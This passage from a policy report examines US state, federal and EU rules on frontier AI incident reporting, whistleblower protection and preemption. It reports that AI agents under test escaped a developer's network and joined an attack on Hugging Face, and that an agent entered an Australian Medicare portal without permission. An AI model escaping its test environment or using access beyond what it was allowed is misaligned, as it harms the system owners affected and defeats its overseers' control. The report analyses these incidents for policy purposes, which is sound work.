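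SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. KQED concludes that it did not require a report, because it covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of evaluation. That conclusion is probably right, but the statute is less clear than KQED suggests. Even if nobody is hurt, a critical safety incident also includes a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not escape from its own network.

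A lawyer for the state could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, whose view might support OpenAI. She objects to describing models as going "rogue" when they pursued an assigned task with a faulty reward. If a judge accepted the state's argument, OpenAI would have had 15 days from its discovery, until August 4, to send a confidential report.

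The New York and Illinois laws would have raised the same problem if they had been in force, because they define a critical incident in nearly the same words. They also set a shorter deadline, 72 hours after a developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If that period began on July 20, the report would have been due about July 23, but it might have begun earlier. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack. Under the 72-hour laws, a developer that had such evidence but didn't draw the obvious conclusion could already be late.

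The EU's rules fit the facts better, since the code of practice has a separate category for cyberattacks. If the incident counted as serious under the EU's definition, OpenAI would have had five days to report it after learning of its models' role, until about July 25. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and one of the models was unreleased. The Commission also couldn't yet enforce the rules in July.

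OpenAI's voluntary announcement on July 21 came before any of these deadlines, and it was public, whereas the reports would have been confidential. The information that followed did not come through SB 53 either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on August 26 and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026).

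Voluntary disclosure worked here partly because Hugging Face had already gone public, so OpenAI may have expected the truth to come out. Nobody knows whether a company would disclose an incident that the victim never noticed. KQED reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that models had escaped from tests. The others may have had no such incidents, or may have chosen not to disclose them.

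OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover an event like the Hugging Face attack, but only the developer would get the information. For the state to get it too, the legislature would have to widen the definition of a reportable incident.

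### The Medicare portal in Australia

On June 18, 2026, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government was not told until September 10, 84 days later.

None of the laws in the table would clearly have prevented the delay. Unauthorized access to a government website injures nobody directly, so it probably wouldn't count as a critical incident in the three states unless the agent had also deceived its developer. Those states' deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, and a developer might not search old test records until another incident prompts it to.

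Even a prompt report would have gone to an American authority, because the state laws require a developer to inform one. None requires the developer to inform the owner of the system its model entered. California's list of permitted recipients doesn't include the Australian government. Australia's breach-notification law generally puts the duty to report on the organization that held the data, which can't report a break-in it doesn't know about.

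California could close this gap by also requiring a developer to notify the owner of any system its model has entered without permission. The rule would protect foreign governments without California conducting foreign policy, since it would regulate only a local company's behaviour. It would also help victims more than another confidential report to a state office, because the owner could change passwords and check what the model accessed.

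### Enforcement in the first year

The public doesn't know how many incident reports California received in 2026 because the reports are confidential and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't begin producing anonymized summaries until January 1, 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

California's most prominent action against a frontier developer relies on laws that predate SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and sued it on November 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). News accounts describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and do not mention SB 53's penalties. Bonta says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents, so the state evidently lacks complete information, whatever it receives under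 SB 53.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has tested the complaint's allegations, and the count of 80 doesn't indicate how serious the other incidents were.

SB 53's fines would be small for the companies they are meant to deter. Anthropic's annualized revenue in February 2026 was $14 billion, or $1 million in less than 40 minutes. A European fine of 3% of that revenue would be $420 million. The European Commission sent information requests in August 2026, as soon as it gained enforcement powers. It can fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, even if the developer's model complies with every other rule.

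The offices that receive the reports vary in their resources. California and Illinois chose emergency management agencies, which know how to coordinate responses to wildfires and floods but have had little reason to employ AI researchers. SB 53 does not charge developers to pay for such staff. New York put its office inside the financial regulator, which has received 72-hour reports of cyberattacks from banks since 2017. Large developers must cover the office's costs, which should make it less vulnerable to state budget cuts, although they may object to the charge. The Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on other subjects.

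Money won't fully solve the shortage of expertise. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released an experimental artificial intelligence model" in July, when OpenAI was testing the models internally. This may just be loose wording in a press release, not a sign that the lawyers misunderstood the case. But officials who read incident reports will have to tell a released model from one in testing, because that determines which duties apply.

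### Reports as evidence

SB 53 gives California officials no power to order a developer to pause, even if they read a report that a model nearly escaped and agree that it is dangerous. The legislators who wrote the three state laws seem to accept this limit. In September 2026 they asked the leading companies to negotiate a common pace of development, with outside verification, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

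State reports also can't contain classified test results. SB 53 allows redactions for national security and requires an explanation of them only as far as secrecy permits. A reader may therefore know that something was removed but not whether it was a serious danger or an ordinary technical detail.

But other people can act on what the developer does disclose. A prosecutor can compare a published safety plan with what the company did. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's complaint includes claims about misleading statements. Such claims are easier to prove when the law has required the company to put its promises in writing. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer whose auditor found missing controls. A hospital can ask why a supplier dropped a test.

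The laws also let the public see when developers weaken their safety commitments. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain thresholds. SB 53 doesn't forbid this, but a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

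Companies that expect prosecutors to quote their safety plans in court will let lawyers edit them, and the plans may become vaguer. Lawsuits can also punish candour if they mostly reach companies that admitted a problem voluntarily. OpenAI disclosed a great deal about the Hugging Face attack and was then sued over it, while a rival that hid a similar incident might never be sued. This is a good reason to make reporting compulsory, so that developers also take a legal risk by staying silent.

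The information that developers redact may be the most durable evidence. All three state laws require a developer that redacts a document to keep the redacted information for five years, which is longer than a presidential term. A future attorney general could subpoena it, and so could a federal government that had reversed its position on regulating AI.

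## Whistleblower protection

Officials who read a developer's safety reports learn only what the developer included. Its employees may have run the tests or argued with the manager who approved the release, so they often learn of a danger before any regulator does. But employees who tell an official can lose their jobs and their shares. Whistleblower law reduces this risk by forbidding employers to punish employees for certain reports and by compensating those who are punished anyway.

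In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

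Two Californian laws, an EU directive and a bill in Congress now deal with the problem in different ways.

| | General Californian law | SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, for AI Act reports | Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force since January 1, 2026 | Protection from retaliation since August 2, 2026 | Still pending in November 2026 |
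| Who has protection | All employees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers, among others | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Violations of law | Serious danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law; serious dangers the company has not dealt with appropriately; security lapses |
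| To whom | Government agencies; supervisors; colleagues who can investigate | California's attorney general; federal authorities; supervisors; colleagues who can investigate | The employer; authorities, including the AI Office; in some cases the public | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; supervisors; colleagues who can investigate |
| Who must prove what | Employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment; employer must then show clearly that it would have acted anyway | Same | Employee shows a report and some harm; employer must justify its action | Same as California |
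| Remedy | Damages, legal fees, fast court orders and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Same | Depends on the member state | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

### California's two laws

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law by their employer. SB 53 made that law more useful to AI workers by giving developers new legal duties. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, an engineer is now protected if she tells the attorney general that her company ignored its published safety plan.

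SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even when no law has been broken. OpenAI probably didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack to California, but one of its safety researchers could have gone to the attorney general if they had good reason to think the same agents could soon cause more than a billion dollars of damage.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. An employee needs only "reasonable cause" for her belief, but her protection against being fired would depend on how a judge later viewed her estimate of the risk.

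It is also unclear who counts as responsible for these risks. It could be a few members of the safety team, or it could be nearly everyone in information security, because the definition of a critical incident includes some thefts of model weights.

The $10,000 penalty won't deter a company with billions in revenue. The court orders are more useful because they can take effect before trial, and an ordinary employment lawsuit could easily outlast several model releases. A judge who finds reasonable cause to believe that a developer retaliated can order temporary relief, and must consider whether the firing would frighten the employee's colleagues into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal.

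Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates and show the reports to directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in a report. Employees may not stay anonymous for long if only a dozen people could have known about the problem.

A larger weakness is that a report may lead to no action. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the developer has broken no law. He can pass the report to other officials, but SB 53 doesn't require any of them to act.

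### The European channel

The European Commission opened a reporting tool at its AI Office in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members of AI companies can use it anonymously, in any official EU language. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and normally to report what it has done within three months (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, eucrim).

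People who used the EU's whistleblower tool for the AI Act in its first eight months had to rely mainly on confidentiality. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* notes that protection from retaliation for AI Act reports began only on August 2, 2026, although reports on some related subjects, such as product safety and privacy, were already protected.

The Directive is more generous than California's laws to people who go to the press. It protects them if earlier reports produced no appropriate action, or if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. The Directive covers only breaches of specified EU laws, but this matters less for frontier models than it might seem, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

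An engineer in San Francisco can use the European tool but may not be protected if she does. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, the Directive protects people whose contracts come under EU law. SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among its protected recipients, so her employer might be able to punish her for telling EU officials something she could safely have told California officials.

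### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

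The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover the whole country and every AI company, whatever the size of its models. An employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill would void any contract that waives these rights, including agreements to go to private arbitration first.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but want changes. Among reports of legal violations, the bill protects only those about federal law, so someone who reported that a developer had broken SB 53 would have no federal protection unless the facts also showed a serious danger or a security lapse. They also object that an employee reporting a danger would have to prove both that it existed and that the company had failed to "appropriately respond"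 to it, which gives the employer an easy defence.

That second objection seems somewhat overstated. The bill also protects an employee who reports what she "reasonably believes" to be such a failure, so she could be wrong about the company's response and still be protected. But the phrase the objection targets would give lawyers plenty to argue about, and other federal whistleblower laws work without it.

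Double back pay may also be worth little to a researcher who is paid mostly in shares. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover equity explicitly, because the case law on unvested shares is unsettled.

### Why states can do this well

States have always written much of the law on hiring and firing. A judge can decide whether a company fired someone for complaining without seeing intelligence reports. The judge needs emails and witnesses, and for the largest American developers most of those are in California. The state doesn't need the developer's cooperation, since the employee brings the case.

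On September 17, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged people who knew of dangerous or unlawful conduct at AI companies to report it (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office takes complaints through a confidential portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists several laws she could use the information to enforce, including the state's data-security law and, from January, the RAISE Act.

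States can't protect whistleblowers from every consequence of being fired. Many AI researchers have work visas that depend on their jobs, and someone on an H-1B visa usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. A California judge can order a company to rehire a whistleblower but can't extend the worker's visa.

### Contractors, remote staff and foreign offices

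Developers often hire contractors to find weaknesses in their models by attacking them. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have protected these contractors, but the legislature removed them from the bill before passing it. A contractor who works full time for one developer could argue that she is legally an employee. Researchers at an independent testing organization would have a harder time arguing this, because the developer doesn't employ them. The federal bill would protect contractors but probably not these researchers, who may know more about a model's dangers than most of the developer's staff.

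Californian labour law generally covers people whose employment contracts it governs. Someone who works from Seattle for a company in San Francisco would have a weaker claim, though she could argue that her managers decided in California to fire her. SB 53 requires developers to notify remote staff of their rights but doesn't specify whether that includes staff in other states.

British law, rather than the EU Whistleblower Directive, covers Google DeepMind employees in London. It protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, regardless of how many people could die.

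### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

SB 53 bars a developer from enforcing a contract that would stop a covered employee from making a protected report. The law would therefore override the kind of promise Kokotajlo refused to sign if the company used that promise to keep an employee from talking to the attorney general, but it wouldn't free anyone to criticize the company in a newspaper.

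Developers could also claim that a report revealed trade secrets, such as how they trained a model. Since 2016, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) has protected people who disclose trade secrets to report or investigate a suspected violation of law from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law. The disclosure must be made solely for that purpose and in confidence, to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official. An employee can therefore take a confidential document to California's attorney general as well as to the FBI. Congress would have to change the statute to end the immunity for disclosures to state officials.

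The trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't clearly cover a report about a danger that is legal, even though SB 53 protects that report from retaliation. It also doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials, and it protects an employee from lawsuits over the secret but not from being fired. California's general whistleblower law has an exception for employers who act against staff for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's own protections contain no such exception, so an employee has good reason to find out whether they cover her.

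### Departures and dismissals in 2026

Nobody outside the attorney general's office knows how many people have used SB 53. The first anonymized summary of employee reports is due in 2027. Until then, the best evidence comes from people who left their jobs and spoke publicly.

In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In February, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with public warnings, according to Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026).

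Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, and that the firings were frightening their former colleagues. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026).

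Common Dreams' *"Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers"* reports that OpenAI accused the three employees it fired of giving information to an outside safety organization. If OpenAI fired them for that, SB 53 probably wouldn't help them, because it doesn't protect disclosures to a nonprofit. It could help if they had warned their managers about a serious danger and could show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. The public facts don't show which account is right.

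These cases show that some employees will speak out despite the risk, but not how many stayed quiet. People with savings and other job offers can best afford to resign publicly.

### An employee who sees a classified result

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco has a security clearance and attends an NSA test of her company's next model. The model shuts down simulated control equipment for power stations by using a flaw that only the government knows about. Her managers say they have fixed the problem and plan to release the model in two weeks, but she thinks the fix doesn't work.

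SB 53 names California's attorney general as someone she can warn, but she can't lawfully give him the test result. The Espionage Act and other federal laws make it a crime to pass certain secrets to people who aren't entitled to receive them, and a state official isn't entitled to the result without federal approval. California can't waive those laws, and SB 53's own terms give federal law priority. Even if nobody prosecuted her, she could lose her clearance and then her job, and no California judge could restore the clearance.

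She would instead have to report through federal channels, such as the congressional intelligence committees or the inspectors general of the NSA and of the intelligence agencies as a whole, who investigate complaints from within the government. Federal law protects an intelligence contractor's employees from retaliation when they lawfully report a substantial and specific danger to public safety through these channels. But her company may have joined the test voluntarily, without a contract, so she might be able to report the danger without being protected from retaliation. The law that protects most other federal contractors' staff excludes work for intelligence agencies. Grassley's bill might fill part of the gap, but it protects only a "lawful act", so it wouldn't let her disclose the secret through any new channel.

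The president, not a court, enforces the protection for intelligence contractors. He can also fire inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the Defense Department's. The congressional committees are more independent of him, particularly once Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. They could question the NSA in a closed hearing, but they couldn't order the company to delay its release.

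The engineer could still tell California what she knows from unclassified work, for example that the company skipped a safety test it had publicly promised to run. She would need to be careful not to disclose anything classified, and even her own lawyer would need federal permission to see that material. The attorney general could then demand the company's unclassified test records, but he would not learn about the power stations.

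## How far Washington can block state and foreign safeguards

California can demand an incident report or protect a whistleblower only while federal law allows it. Congress could end much of that power with one statute. The president can sue a state, withhold some of its federal money or pressure its politicians, but he can't repeal its laws. Washington has no legal power over foreign laws, so it has to deter foreign governments from enforcing them.

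### The moratorium and its successors

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly any law on AI for ten years. Senators tried to make the ban more acceptable by exempting laws that don't single out AI, linking it to new federal broadband money and, at one point, halving its length. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

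In *AI Federalism* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI mainly objects that the moratorium would have displaced so much state law without replacing it. When Congress deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978, states kept their laws on pilots' licences, damaged luggage and the use of land around airports. Congress also knew what it was giving up, because states and federal agencies had regulated aviation for decades. Bullock writes that a similar ban in the early days of electricity would have left the federal government licensing electricians.

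Republicans tried to revive preemption in November 2025 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). They tried to add it to the annual defence bill and failed again. Bullock expected that any later attempt would have to offer real federal policy in exchange, since it would need Democratic votes in the Senate. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) also concluded that preemption requires a deal between the parties. The 2026 proposals were attempts at such a deal.

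| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long | What would replace them | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI | Ten years at first | Nothing | The Senate removed it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model | Three years | Federal disclosure, incident reports and audits | The sponsors replaced it with the FRONTIER Act |
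| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date | Similar federal duties, plus emergency orders | In a House committee |
| Rep. Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal one | Not yet clear | Broader federal duties | No bill text |

### Why a good federal bill could be a net loss

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)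 also reads the draft as covering all three.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but concludes that passing it would do more harm than good.

Bullock praises the powers that the federal proposal would give federal officials. The Commerce Department's testing centre would get $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, and authority to write binding rules. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency clear power to set detailed standards for them, so auditors, whom the developers pay, may compete for business by being lenient. The federal centre could license auditors and revoke their licences, and it could set a minimum quality for safety plans. Bullock calls the plan that xAI published under California's law cursory, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

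The draft's drawback is its ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. No existing statute uses that phrase, but Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, not what the state calls it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could no longer walk. Federal law reserved the running of slaughterhouses to federal rules, and the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. In the later case over Proposition 12, nobody claimed that a federal statute displaced the California law. A child-safety rule for chatbots might be struck down for the same reason as the meat ban if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child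 sexual abuse material, even though that ban has little to do with the catastrophic risks that the federal framework addresses.

He worries even more about laws that states have not written yet. States pass AI laws far more easily than Congress does, and a freeze lasting until 2029 would cover years in which the dangers may become much clearer. On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. This part of the argument depends on states passing stronger laws, and they might not. But California, New York and Illinois, which had no frontier laws, passed three in about a year, while Congress passed none.

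### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Trahan's office, Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, came to support the bill because its preemption covers only subjects the bill regulates.

Section 9(b) of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage it, and incident reports. "New" could mean only duties that states create after the bill passes, which would leave California's SB 53 in force, or any duty beyond what federal law requires, which would block SB 53's main provisions. The second reading is more likely, because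 the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, and the clause forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them.

The bill would let states keep their purchasing rules, their protections for minors and their laws that apply to everyone, which probably include the nuisance and unfair-competition laws behind California's suit against OpenAI. It also doesn't list whistleblower protection among the three areas. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That would matter less in California, because the state's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report violations of federal law.

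In return, the country would gain a power it now lacks, to suspend a model's training, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary could do this for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days. Federal officials could not restrict a model on that ground in any other way, so they could not send another export letter like the one about Fable 5 if the stated reason were an imminent catastrophe. This limit would apply only to federal officials, so a California judge could still act under the state's general laws.

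The bill is narrower than the June draft, but a change in federal policy could do more harm under it because its preemption never expires. Obernolte and Trahan, writing about the earlier draft in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, said a framework must be durable enough to survive changes of administration. The FRONTIER Act would give a hostile administration several ways to weaken it. A new Commerce official could raise, by rule, the computing and spending thresholds that determine which developers have federal duties. The ban on state duties doesn't depend on those thresholds, so a developer could be freed from federal duties without becoming subject to state ones. The official would have to aim the thresholds at developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, and a court might strike down an extreme increase, but a moderate one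 would be hard to challenge.

State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. However, if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, and a federal settlement might end it.

The bill gives Commerce 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, but section 9 has no delayed start, so developers might have nobody to report to for half a year. Congress could easily fix this by keeping state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill overall, asked for this in comments that Capitol Releases reproduces.

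### A federal floor and the new Congress

On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would change section 9 to floor preemption, which would leave stronger state laws in force. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. By November 29 she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

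A federal floor would leave stronger state laws in place, so someone would have to decide which law is stronger. The FRONTIER Act requires incident reports within 72 hours and California allows 15 days, so California's deadline is weaker. But California's fullest duties apply to any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue, while the federal bill's threshold also includes at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. For a company that meets the revenue threshold but not the spending threshold, California's law would be stronger. Congress would need to say whether courts should compare whole laws or individual provisions.

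The November elections make broad preemption very unlikely for the next two years. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats from January 2027. A ban on state AI laws would need at least 16 Democratic votes even if every Republican supported it, and Democratic leaders in both chambers could refuse to schedule a vote. A federal floor would need as few as four Republican votes, but Trump could veto it. If neither bill passes, state laws stay in force.

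According to Keith, nobody on a December 1 panel about preemption expected a comprehensive law within a year, although the trade group's representative expected some federal movement. The elections also gave Democrats full control of six more states and new attorneys general in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More states may therefore pass frontier laws before Congress acts, and more will have officials willing to defend those laws in court.

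### The case for one rulebook

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its president, Matt Schruers, said on the panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wants rules a company can follow in all fifty states. He pointed to laws that require a service to verify users' ages but limit the personal information it may collect to do so. These conflicts are most expensive for small companies to resolve, and some may leave a state.

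This is a real problem, and a federal floor might not solve it, because companies would still have to follow any stronger state rules. CCIA also estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in tax revenue from faster growth. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow AI adoption.

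But Schruers's examples mostly concern consumer products. Frontier developers, which are among the companies best able to afford lawyers, face three state laws that copy much of one another. The FRONTIER Act would make rules uniform where they are already quite similar and leave age verification largely to the states. Industry's best argument about frontier laws is that later state laws may differ much more.

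Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then use ordinary conflict preemption to settle any direct clashes with state law. This would give companies a common standard without a broad ban on state laws, but only if Congress can agree on the strongest rules in the country.

### What the president can do without Congress

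In November 2025 Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI. When Congress didn't pass one, he signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) called California the hardest hit because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

Butler replied that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He is right, and each of the order's measures needs a court, a statute or a state's cooperation to have any effect.

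The most direct measure is the Justice Department's task force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily or conflicts with an existing federal statute. Neither argument looks strong against a law that requires publishing a safety plan.

A developer might have a stronger case under the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because that part compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. California could answer that a safety plan describes a company's own product and that an incident report goes confidentially to the government. Still, the obvious section to challenge would be one that requires companies to publish their views on catastrophic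 risk.

The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, which dealt mainly with discrimination, but Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on it. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a version based on notices to consumers, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuits probably helped bring about the change, but they were not the only cause. Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it. By the end of November, the task force had apparently won no ruling against a state AI law.

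The order also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any money from a federal broadband programme that is left over after they pay for building networks. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Congress had written that condition clearly into law, whereas the president added this one himself, months after the Senate had removed a provision linking broadband money to state AI laws from the budget bill. The Senate's vote made no law, so it doesn't settle whether the condition is legal, but a state that lost money would have a good case. Even if the condition is legal, a state can keep its AI law and give up the funds.

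The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted on July 1, 2026, to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's original one would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. A federal agency can displace state law with a binding regulation if Congress has given it that power, but a policy statement isn't a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) claim, in the introduction to a rule, that federal drug labelling overrode state lawsuits. The FTC has asked for comments, which the FDA had not done on that point, but it would still need a judge to agree with its reading of the law.

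Congress could restrain these efforts by refusing to fund them. A bill from Senator Ed Markey would bar federal agencies from spending money to carry out the order, according to Legisletter's *AI Regulation*. Trump would surely veto the bill if it passed on its own, but he would find it harder to veto a large spending bill that included the same ban.

### The White House letter to Utah

The administration's clearest success against a frontier AI bill, Utah's HB 286, required no lawsuit or money. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator and former Google employee, proposed the bill in 2026. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans, publish child protection plans for chatbots popular with minors, and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have let whistleblowers sue employers who punished them.

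On February 12 the White House sent the Republican leader of the Utah Senate a letter calling a state AI bill "unfixable" and saying it was "categorically opposed" to it. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force. It presumably mattered because Utah's leaders belong to the president's party, and a similar letter to California's Democratic leaders would achieve little.

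Fiefia then challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Voters may have had many reasons, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't keep him from winning. He plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. HB 286 is largely about catastrophic risk, so under his own division most of it would fall to the federal government. He says states stepped in because Congress did nothing. His position is therefore closer to the FRONTIER Act than it first appears, as long as the federal duties are real and take effect before the state ones end. He also rejects a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

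### American pressure on foreign regulators

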